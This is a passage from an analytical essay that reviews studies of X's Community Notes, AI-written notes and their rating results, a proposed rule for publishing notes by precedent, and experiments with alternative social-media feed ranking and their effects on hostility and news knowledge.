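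Measuring a note's total effect requires estimating how far the same post would have spread without it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023, recording their engagement numbers every five minutes. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", an average of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match the real post's history up to the moment its note appeared.

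For example, suppose a post has 100, 200 and 300 reposts after one, two and three hours, and its note appears at the three-hour mark. One comparison post has 50, 100 and 150 reposts at those times, and another has 150, 300 and 450, so their average matches the first post. If the two later reach 250 and 750, their average of 500 is the estimate for the first post without a note. If the first post actually reaches 400, the note has halved its remaining growth, from 200 to 100, but has cut its total by only 20%.

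Slaughter and colleagues report both measures. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of activity that was still to come when the note appeared:

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 41% |

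As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, as expected if the synthetic controls were sound.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a larger sample of 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each post that had a public note with a similar post that had none, matching on characteristics such as the author's followers and the post's topic, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups. For example, if the noted posts fall from 100 reposts an hour to 20 while their matches fall from 100 to 50, the researchers attribute the drop to 50 to natural decline and the further drop from 50 to 20, a 60% reduction, to the note.

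The actual estimate was 61.2%, and the effect grew from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth. Dates partly explain why this estimate is higher than Slaughter and colleagues' 46%. Notes became more effective as the program matured, and earlier monthly estimates by Chuai's group, for March to June 2023, ranged from 46% to 55%.

Notes also led authors to delete their posts. Here Chuai and colleagues used the 0.40 score that a note needed to appear. Posts whose notes scored just above the line should be much like posts whose notes scored just below it, except that readers could see the note. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher just above the line. If authors would otherwise delete 5% of such posts, that means they delete about 9%. (Miller and colleagues cite 62% and 103% for the two effects, from an earlier version of the paper.)

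These results are some evidence against the view that people's motives are the main limit. Chuai and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning users cut back on reposting by almost the same amount, about 63%. So did heavy consumers of misinformation. Users who had interacted with the post's author before still cut back by 59%, compared with 68% for strangers. Notes were somewhat less effective on political and health topics. However, a note becomes public only if raters from both camps find it helpful, so these studies cover only the notes least likely to offend either side. They don't show how Pratt's supporters would have reacted to the notes that raters never agreed on.

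According to Chuai and colleagues, X didn't rank posts lower for having a note, so the drops in reposts and views came from users' own choices. That helps explain why views fell so much less than reposts. Meta has claimed that labeling false posts and showing them to fewer people cut later sharing by about 80%. The figure is the company's own, but a platform could clearly get a larger effect by showing noted posts to fewer people, without better notes or a better AI model.

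### What changed at launch

In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) found no convincing drop in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter made notes public, although we would expect one if notes work this well.

During the pilot, contributors rated notes that ordinary users couldn't see. The researchers could therefore measure how retweets of misleading tweets with helpful notes changed after the American launch in October 2022, and compare that with the change for tweets whose notes hadn't qualified as helpful. By this comparison, retweets fell by 35.5%.

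Then the researchers repeated the calculation with tweets that contributors had described as *not* misleading. Twitter never displays notes of that kind, so the launch shouldn't have affected these tweets, but their retweets fell by 39.5%. Something else on the platform had evidently changed at about the same time. When the researchers compared misleading tweets directly with the apparently true ones, they found no statistically significant effect.

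There may still have been an effect. The direct comparison estimates about 17% fewer retweets after the American launch, but its standard error implies a range from 41% fewer to 17% more. The later studies put the reduction over a post's whole life at 11.6% and 14.9%, well inside that range. The launch study had only the final number of retweets for each tweet, so it couldn't separate those before the note from those after it. It was too imprecise to detect an effect of the size the later studies found, though it does rule out a very large one.

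### Why so much of the benefit disappears

The reduction is 61% after a note appears but only 15% overall, mostly because notes appear late. In Chuai and colleagues' later data, noted posts got half of their reposts within about six hours, but the median note appeared after 18.1 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes appeared before the post had received half of its reposts.

Slaughter and colleagues split the notes into four groups by how quickly they appeared. The fastest quarter, which appeared within 12 hours, cut total reposts by 24.9%. The slowest quarter took at least 47 hours and cut them by 0.1%. Views in the slowest group grew 13.6% more than expected, so very late notes may draw attention to old posts.

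Chuai's launch study found that after Community Notes launched worldwide, volunteers took an average of 1.82 days to write a note, and notes that became public appeared an average of 2.23 days after the post. The two averages cover different sets of notes, and a few very late notes raise both, so the difference between them doesn't measure how long rating took. But they suggest that slow writing was a serious part of the delay, along with slow agreement among raters. AI might therefore save more time than the raters' delays alone would indicate.

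The other large loss is that most posts with a proposed note never show one. According to Laprevotte, *Supernotes* (2024) found that this happens to 91% of them. The share of posts that did show a note was higher in other samples, at 16.9% in Slaughter and colleagues' sample and 15.2% in Chuai and colleagues' later study.

Laprevotte also reports that notes have usually appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. With these figures, a simple chain gives the share of engagement that notes prevent, among all posts for which somebody proposed a note:

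0.09 covered × 0.20 of engagement left × 0.46 reduction = 0.008, or 0.8%.

With a 62% reduction, the result is 1.1%. So Community Notes prevents about 1% of the engagement it was meant to reduce, even though a post's spread falls by roughly half once a note appears on it.

This illustration probably understates the effect because it treats all posts as equally popular, and popular posts are more likely to get a public note. In the launch study, tweets with helpful notes got two to three times as many retweets as tweets whose notes didn't qualify, after adjusting for factors such as the author's followers. If posts with notes got two and a half times as much engagement as other posts, the 9% with notes would account for about 20% of engagement, and the chain would give about 2%. Multiplying the coverage and whole-life reduction from Slaughter and colleagues also gives about 2% (0.169 × 0.116).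 Neither estimate counts posts that authors deleted because of a note.

More importantly, the chain counts only the engagement that notes prevented. Notes are meant to inform people, and someone who sees a false post with a correct note beneath it may learn the truth. Slaughter and colleagues' averages imply that a post with a note got about a million of its 2.73 million views, or 37%, after the note appeared. If such posts account for 9% to 20% of all views, then a note was visible in 3% to 7% of all views. Some people will have ignored the note, but this share is still several times higher than 1%.

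However, the chain starts with posts that somebody has already noticed and written about. The share for misinformation as a whole must be lower once the misleading posts that nobody wrote about are counted. Slaughter and colleagues say their data can't show how many such posts there are.

Raising coverage from 9% to 100% would multiply the result by 11, the largest possible gain. Showing every note immediately would multiply it by five, and notes that stopped all further engagement would multiply it by about two. But not every post with a proposed note deserves one. If only half do, covering all of those would multiply the result by less than six, about as much as showing every note immediately.

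Speed may also be the easier of the two to improve. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note that became public had appeared two hours after the post, notes would have cut total reposts by 52.3% instead of 14.9%, three and a half times the benefit from the same notes. Notes so persuasive that they stopped all further reposts would at most have about doubled the benefit, because most of the reposting was already over when they appeared. This fits the view that the process around the notes limited their effect more than their quality did, but it leaves open whether AI could speed up that process.

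### Where volunteers get their facts

The volunteers who write Community Notes depend partly on the work of professional fact-checkers, even though people often present the program as a replacement for them. According to Miller and colleagues' summary of Borenstein and colleagues (2025), notes on misleading claims that others had already documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources.

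Augenstein and colleagues explain why. Sometimes the information needed to check a claim isn't online, and somebody has to call a witness or an expert. Few volunteers do that, so they tend to rely on a professional who has. When the evidence is public, volunteers can check the claim themselves, as the writers of the Pratt notes did with the county's results page. In the vaccine study, 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, and another 44% cited moderately credible ones, a group that includes fact-checkers and major news outlets. In all these cases, someone other than the note writer had done the original research, but often that person wasn't a fact-checker.

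It isn't clear whether crowds or expert fact-checkers are faster. Augenstein and colleagues cite one study in which the crowd was faster in fewer than 6% of cases, and another in which groups of 20 to 30 people with different politics could reach accurate verdicts sooner than experts. Miller and colleagues cite a third that found community approaches faster. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If a volunteer links to a fact-checker's year-old article under today's post, the fact-checker debunked the rumor first, but the volunteer may be the first to reach the post's readers.

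Notes are also valuable because they can put existing fact-checks in front of people who would never have looked for them, often within a day. Professional fact-checks mostly sit on the fact-checkers' own websites, and Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited such a site. During the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared, according to Laprevotte.

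But this works only while someone is publishing fact-checks. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States when it introduced its own version of Community Notes. If fact-checkers publish less as a result, volunteers will find it harder to check claims that take a phone call to verify.

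## What changed when AI began writing notes

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes on September 2, 2025, but left the rating to people. The following year is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a shortage of writers had been limiting the program.

AI note writing grew quickly. The independent developer nathanpmyoung reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's notes had over 700,000 views within three weeks. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November an AI account with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor since September. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors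 wrote 50.3% of notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

### How a program earns the right to write

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can build an AI note writer. X holds its notes to the usual requirements of at most 280 characters and at least one link to a source. But raters see none of its notes until it passes a test on the 50 most recent ones.

Miller and colleagues describe three checks. The links must work in at least 95% of the notes, and a classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the program's notes must score higher than the bottom fifth of publicly shown notes.

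The last requirement is lenient, since 80% of the shown notes would meet it. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. The remaining 32 published notes.

A daily quota does much more of the selecting. It depends on the program's hit rate over its recent notes:

hit rate = (shown notes − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

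A program with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day. At 15% it can write 200, and at 20% it can write the maximum of 500. Among human notes with enough ratings for a verdict, 10.4% appear publicly and 9.0% end up rated unhelpful. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%, which would give a program the minimum of five notes a day. If raters reject eight of a program's last ten notes with a verdict, its quota drops to two notes a day.

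X also controls which posts the programs can write about. A post enters their feeds when users request a note or ask something like "@grok is this true?" The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, all with several requests. The largest has about 24,000 and includes posts with only one request or question. Only programs with a strong recent record can use the largest feed.

These rules discourage proposing notes that will probably fail. X chose the rules, and the results below depend on them as well as on the AI.

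### How X's own writer works

The most productive AI writer is the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team built and released as open source. It uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as outsiders' programs. The table shows its work on posts from the largest feed between June 2 and June 29, 2026.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Chosen for writing | 116,649 |
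| Note drafted | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Note shown publicly | 946 |

A small neural network chooses the posts by predicting whether each will get a public note, using the post's text, its engagement so far and the author's history. It discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed but keeps about three-quarters of those on which a human-written note eventually appeared.

Two versions of Grok then research the post on the web and on X. The team trained one of them on Community Notes data. Each can draft up to three notes or decline to write, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.

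Three more models filter the drafts. The first predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. The second compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, looking for mistakes that caused the writer's earlier notes to fail. The third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. For example, if a note claims that a picture is old, the source has to contain that exact picture. On the largest feed, 88% of the posts with a draft end up with no submitted note.

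The program checks a note's ratings every minute. A simple statistical model uses the ratings, counted separately for raters with different viewpoints, to predict whether the note will succeed. If the model predicts failure, the program can delete the note after as few as three ratings. It may also propose a revised note one or three hours later, if the revision differs enough from the original. Deleted notes still count against the quota, so the program can't protect its record by withdrawing failures.

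Language models do the research, drafting and most of the filtering here. Choosing and deleting, which save raters a lot of time, use the older, simpler kind of AI.

### What happened to the number of notes

According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes shown to the public each day rose by 86.0% between the four weeks before the first AI writer began and the four weeks to September 20, 2026. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes, but received 22% of the ratings. It therefore produced about 3.8 times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined [(52/22) / (48/78)].

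Miller and colleagues run the system they are evaluating, although outsiders can check much of the evaluation using public data. A bigger problem is that the 86% is a before-and-after comparison, and X also introduced the Gaussian scorer in November 2025. That scorer needs fewer ratings, which would probably have raised the total even without AI writers.

The 86% increase also doesn't measure how many AI notes replaced human ones. Suppose 100 notes a day reached the public before and 186 do now. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, it wrote 97 of them and everyone else wrote 89. Other writers' successful notes would then have fallen by 11%, and human writers' by more, because the 89 include notes by other AI programs.

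Some people probably saw a good AI note and decided not to write their own. Where the Community Writer and somebody else both had a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. So a few of the posts that had only AI notes in June would probably have got a human-written note eventually. But if the rough numbers above are right, most of the AI notes did not replace human ones.

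An AI writer can keep its use of ratings low by deleting notes early and by choosing posts on which people are likely to agree, which avoids long disputes. Both practices save volunteers time, but neither is evidence that the AI's notes are better than human ones.

### Better notes or easier posts?

Two outside evaluations seem to contradict each other. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker found that human notes did better, at 18.0% compared with 13.1% for AI notes.

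The R Street study covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. Part of the gap comes from which notes the study counts. Human writers classified the post as not misleading in 17.6% of their notes, while AI writers never did. If X still keeps such notes from the public, as Twitter did, about 10.8% of the remaining human notes were shown.

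Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Grok searched for evidence, and a small OpenAI model decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. People wrote 1,332 notes on those posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings in all.

On these posts, human notes succeeded about twice as often as human notes overall did in the R Street Institute's data. Notes by anyone seem to have a better chance on the posts that reach AI writers, which probably explains much of the AI lead the institute found.

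The AI notes in the field study were at a disadvantage because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker tried several ways to remove this handicap:

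| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Shown publicly, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Shown publicly, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Average score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The differences in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. The last row slightly favors AI, and it is the fairest of these comparisons because the same people judged both notes. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, the AI note was rated higher 54% of the time.

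On average, raters of every viewpoint rated AI notes "helpful" more often than human notes. For the typical note, the share of "helpful" ratings was 80% for AI notes and 68% for human notes among left-leaning raters, 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. But after Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the AI advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale among left-leaning and neutral raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Because the formula requires approval from both sides, only part of this advantage will lead to extra public notes.

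Raters' tags help explain the pattern. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But they were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The R Street study describes one note that correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about the discussion there. It estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours over seven months rating AI notes as unnecessary.

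AI did little to speed up the judging. In the R Street data, the median time from a note's submission to its first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. The difference is not statistically significant.

The programs also had to wait for posts to reach them. In June 2026, the median post was three hours old when it reached the largest feed and ten hours old when it reached the smallest. Three hours of waiting plus six hours of rating makes nine hours, even if drafting is instant. In earlier data, posts that received notes got half of their reposts within about six hours. Faster drafting can't close that gap, but X could release posts to the programs sooner.

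### Combining human and AI work

AI can also improve notes that people have already written. The *Supernotes* experiment tested this in 2024, before X let any program write notes. A language model read several undecided notes on a post and combined them in 100 different ways. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, simulated a varied jury of raters and picked the version most likely to win broad approval.

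The 42 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, preferred the combined note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up study, 20 new participants preferred the combined note to a randomly chosen AI summary 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury, and not just good writing, contributed to the combined note's appeal.

That 75% is much higher than the 54% from the field study, partly because the set-ups differed. The combined notes could draw on several people's research, whereas Li and Bakker's program worked without seeing anyone else's notes. The experiment also used only posts for which the simulated jury had predicted that the combined note would beat its rivals and pass X's threshold. And it paid people to rate every note they were given, while people on X can scroll past.

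X tried a different combination in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note on request, and contributors then refine it through ratings and suggestions (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). Only contributors with a good writing record can trigger a draft.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 5, covering 10,600 posts. After human feedback, final versions scored higher than first drafts. The most useful suggestions included those that challenged the draft's main claim. Grok rarely adopted suggestions that made value judgments, or the 4.8% of suggestions that objected to using AI at all.

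Yet only 1.8% of the versions reached the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Counting posts instead of versions raises the figure to 3.3% at most.

The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, so at least half of the collaborative notes had almost no chance. X also treats each revision as a new note, so an improved draft has to collect ratings again, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

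De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using ratings from people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion has shifted. This would change only how X counts ratings and leave the AI as it is.

The low success rate may also reflect which posts received collaborative notes, since 76.5% of those posts had no other kind of note. Some were probably too obscure to attract many raters under any rules.

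### The shortage of ratings

AI made notes easy to write, so the limits of volunteers' attention became more obvious. More than half of the undecided notes still had too few ratings to appear, even though the R Street data contains about 33.6 million ratings, an average of 79 per note. Most ratings go to a minority of notes because people tend to rate notes on posts they happen to see.

The shortage therefore depends partly on how X directs its raters. R Street Institute proposes sending them first to notes by writers with good records. It counts 7,040 AI notes that were still waiting for enough ratings and projects that 6,193 of them would reach the public if they were fully rated. That would more than double the number of successful AI notes.

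This projection looks far too optimistic. It assumes that 88.8% of the waiting notes would be judged helpful, the same share as among AI notes that had already received a verdict. But that figure leaves out notes that X's filter had blocked because the ratings were too divided. The study's numbers imply about 15,500 blocked AI notes, more than twice as many as were waiting. Including them lowers the share judged helpful to 26%. At that rate, the 7,040 waiting notes would yield about 1,800 extra public notes.

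More ratings would therefore help some notes, but disagreement held back more notes than a lack of attention did. Collecting more ratings on a divisive note may just confirm that people disagree about it.

### Publishing notes by precedent

Another option is to get more out of the ratings that already exist. In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a rule that compares each undecided note with notes that X published in the past, and publishes it if its ratings are stronger than those that were enough for publication before.

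The comparison ignores what the notes are about. It uses X's existing estimates to divide raters into two sides, and takes four measurements on each. Support is how far ratings exceed what each rater usually gives, added up, and opposition is how far they fall short. The other two measurements count the raters and the strongly partisan raters. An example with invented numbers, giving side 1 and then side 2, shows how it works:

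| | New note | Old note A | Old note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.0 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 2.1 | 3.4 / 1.9 |
| Opposition | 0.3 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 1.0 |
| Raters | 9 / 8 | 8 / 7 | 10 / 6 |
| Strongly partisan raters | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 |

The new note matches or beats old note A on all eight measurements, so A counts as a precedent. Old note B is not a precedent because it had more support and less opposition on side 1 than the new note.

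The new note needs five precedents like A. No note that raters rejected in the past may match or beat it on all eight measurements, and its total support must amount to about eight typical ratings. It must still meet all these conditions after the computer adds one imaginary, strongly negative rating to either side. If that rating adds 0.8 to the opposition, the new note's opposition could rise to 1.1 on side 1 or 1.2 on side 2, and the note would still beat A.

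This rule has nothing like the nine phantom ratings that pull down a note's score in X's core formula. A "helpful" rating can also no longer hurt a note, because extra support can only make the comparison easier to win.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the public data for 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X didn't. If X had kept its own system and added the rule, it would have published 39% more notes without any improvement in the writing.

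The extra notes seem reasonably good. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which gives a check on the views of people who seek notes out. When these randomly chosen users gave a clear verdict on the extra notes, it was "helpful" 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all notes X published.

The gain in speed was smaller. For notes that both systems published, the rule published them a median of 0.9 hours earlier, after allowing for X's processing delays. That won't make many more corrections arrive in time if the median note appears 18 hours after the post, as it did in the data from before AI writers.

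A replay also can't show how people would respond to notes published earlier, because earlier publication changes who sees and rates them. About a third of the notes that the rule admitted early would have failed on their final ratings. X could keep checking these notes and withdraw the ones that fail, which would leave 22,351 of the extra notes.

The rule would also change how easily accounts could manipulate notes. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together could push through 17.7% of their targets, up from 4.0%.

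The choice of rule may not matter much. Laprevotte also tried loosening his reconstruction of the Gaussian scorer, and the notes added only by that change did slightly better with random raters than the notes added only by his rule. X's current settings evidently hold back many acceptable notes, and more than one change would release them.

### What the year means for each position

Advocates of better AI predicted that capable AI would greatly improve results, and the number of public notes did nearly double. The improvement came mainly from quantity. The AI notes were about as good as human ones or slightly better, but programs could screen hundreds of thousands of posts a month, which volunteers couldn't. Li and Bakker's AI note writer reached this quality with small, inexpensive models, so better prose from a stronger model might add little.

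The effect on what people see is harder to estimate. Before AI began writing notes, notes prevented perhaps 1% to 2% of engagement with the posts they were meant for. If the new notes are as timely as the old ones and appear on equally popular posts, an 86% increase would raise that to between 2% and 4% of engagement with the same pool of posts.

The design view implied that new rules would bring larger gains than new AI. The precedent rule's 39% gain is smaller than the 86% gain from AI, and it comes from a replay. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the rule was applied to a pool that already included AI-written notes. If both gains held up in full, they would multiply.

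Collaborative Notes offer better evidence for the design view. Grok drafts both these notes and the Community Writer's, but 8% to 11% of posts where the Community Writer submitted a first note ended up with a public note, at least twice the rate for collaborative notes. Differences between the posts may explain some of that gap. Still, a capable model isn't enough if the system around it gives each new draft so few ratings.

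The political notes are the most relevant to the view that people's motives limit collective truth-seeking. In the R Street data, AI notes on politics reached the public 15.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for human notes. The relative gap was smaller for celebrity news (22.2% and 11.2%). Neutral wording may have overcome some partisan resistance, although the programs may also have picked easier political posts. That wording didn't help with the rumor about Spencer Pratt's votes, where raters couldn't agree on the AI-written notes either.

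## Whether different feeds and rewards improve what people share and believe

Community Notes adds corrections to posts, but it doesn't change the feed that spreads those posts or the likes that reward people for writing them. If platform design is the bottleneck, changing feeds and rewards should clearly improve what people share and believe. Researchers have tested both, in some cases on thousands of real users for months.

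The experiments measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Accuracy of beliefs is how well people tell true claims from false ones. Accuracy of sharing is whether they pass on true claims more readily than false ones. Hostility is how much they dislike the other political side. Each can change without the others. Someone could repost the Pratt rumor as a taunt while knowing it was false, and someone else could come to dislike the other party less while still believing the rumor. Most large experiments on feeds tested ways to reduce hostility, so their successes are weak evidence that people became better informed.

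### Turning the algorithm off

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested one on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. Among about 40,000 volunteers, those with the chronological feed spent around half as much time on the platforms as the others (Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*).

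On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the amount of uncivil content people saw and showed them more from moderate friends. But on both platforms it showed them more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Neither hostility nor political knowledge changed detectably.

Other experiments during the same election had similar results. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which drastically reduced how much political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. It had no substantive effect on polarization, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. It did lower volunteers' knowledge of the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political ads for six weeks for some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users had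 no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or whether people considered the election legitimate.

These results suggest that switching off the algorithm is not enough. They are weaker evidence against better ranking, because sorting posts by time doesn't favor true ones. Tech Policy Press doubts that a chronological feed was ever a reasonable alternative. Frances Haugen objected to the timing, saying in an interview that by late 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

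An experiment on X gives her objection some support. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Because 24% of the users had previously chosen the chronological feed, the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

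| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The second column covers 3,759 people and the first only about 1,200, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the second column's lack of significant effects.

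The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news outlets. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users keep following such accounts after switching it off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss much of what the algorithm has already done.

So a feed can change political opinions, which supports the design view. But people who had deliberately avoided the default feed may have reacted to it more strongly than most users would. The opinions in the table are also mostly about priorities and judgments, which nobody can score as true or false. Hostility didn't change in either direction.

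### Moving hostile posts down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed where certain posts appeared in the feeds X's algorithm produced. They didn't need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each feed and rearranged it within about three seconds.

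A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and biased evaluation of politicized facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed anything.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the treatment group's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%.

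Participants then rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Both 95% confidence intervals barely exclude zero. People also reported less anger and sadness while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

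Cutting hostile posts by 91% lowered their share of the feed by nearly ten percentage points, while increasing them by 23% raised it by only about two and a half, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. The added posts may have been unusually provocative, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference.

This experiment changed hostility within a week, which the chronological feeds hadn't done in months. It's a better test of what ranking can achieve, because it targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. But Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings and emotions, so we don't know whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

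### Five feeds for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test. It began as a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. The organizers chose three entries and added two algorithms of their own. A browser extension then applied the five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025, with one group keeping the normal feeds.

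The table gives each feed's effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from each other. Negative numbers mean less hostility or less knowledge.

| Feed | What it did | Hostility | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities like curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | +0.041 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 | −0.028 |
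| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from credible news outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | −0.089 |

Taken together, the five feeds reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, from a typical gap of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of rising polarization, which makes the change sound larger. About half of the change came from people cooling toward their own party rather than warming to the other.

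Individually, only the second and last feeds reduced hostility significantly. The differences between feeds are too small to rank them with any confidence.

Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. And because the experiment altered only a few thousand feeds, politicians and other prolific posters had no reason to write differently. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment couldn't test the second.

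The last column of the table matters more for collective truth-seeking, and none of its results is statistically significant. In each survey, participants saw five recent political headlines and said which events had really happened. The researchers had altered two or three of the headlines to make them false. In one false headline, a federal court had ruled that Google was *not* an illegal monopoly. Even the feed that added news didn't help people with this test.

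Five headlines make a crude test, though. The uncertainty around the knowledge result is almost four times as large as that around the hostility result, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.03 or 0.05 standard deviations. Add News also picked stories similar to what each person already read, so someone could have learned a lot about local housing from it without scoring any higher on a test about national politics.

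The new feeds lowered knowledge scores by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats, while Democrats' scores didn't change significantly. Stray and colleagues made many subgroup comparisons, so this could be chance. It's still a reason to measure knowledge better next time, because a feed that makes people calmer by showing them less politics might also leave them less informed.

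### When the design includes AI

All five feeds relied on language models. Google's classifiers, built on its PaLM 2 model, scored posts for traits such as reasoning, respect and insults. GPT-4o looked for posts that challenged stereotypes. Add News used a smaller model to match stories to each person's interests.

This makes the design view and the AI view harder to separate. Platforms have always been able to sort posts by time or predicted clicks. Sorting them by whether they treat opponents fairly requires reading them, and only a language model can do that well for every post in a feed. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the work doesn't require today's best AI.

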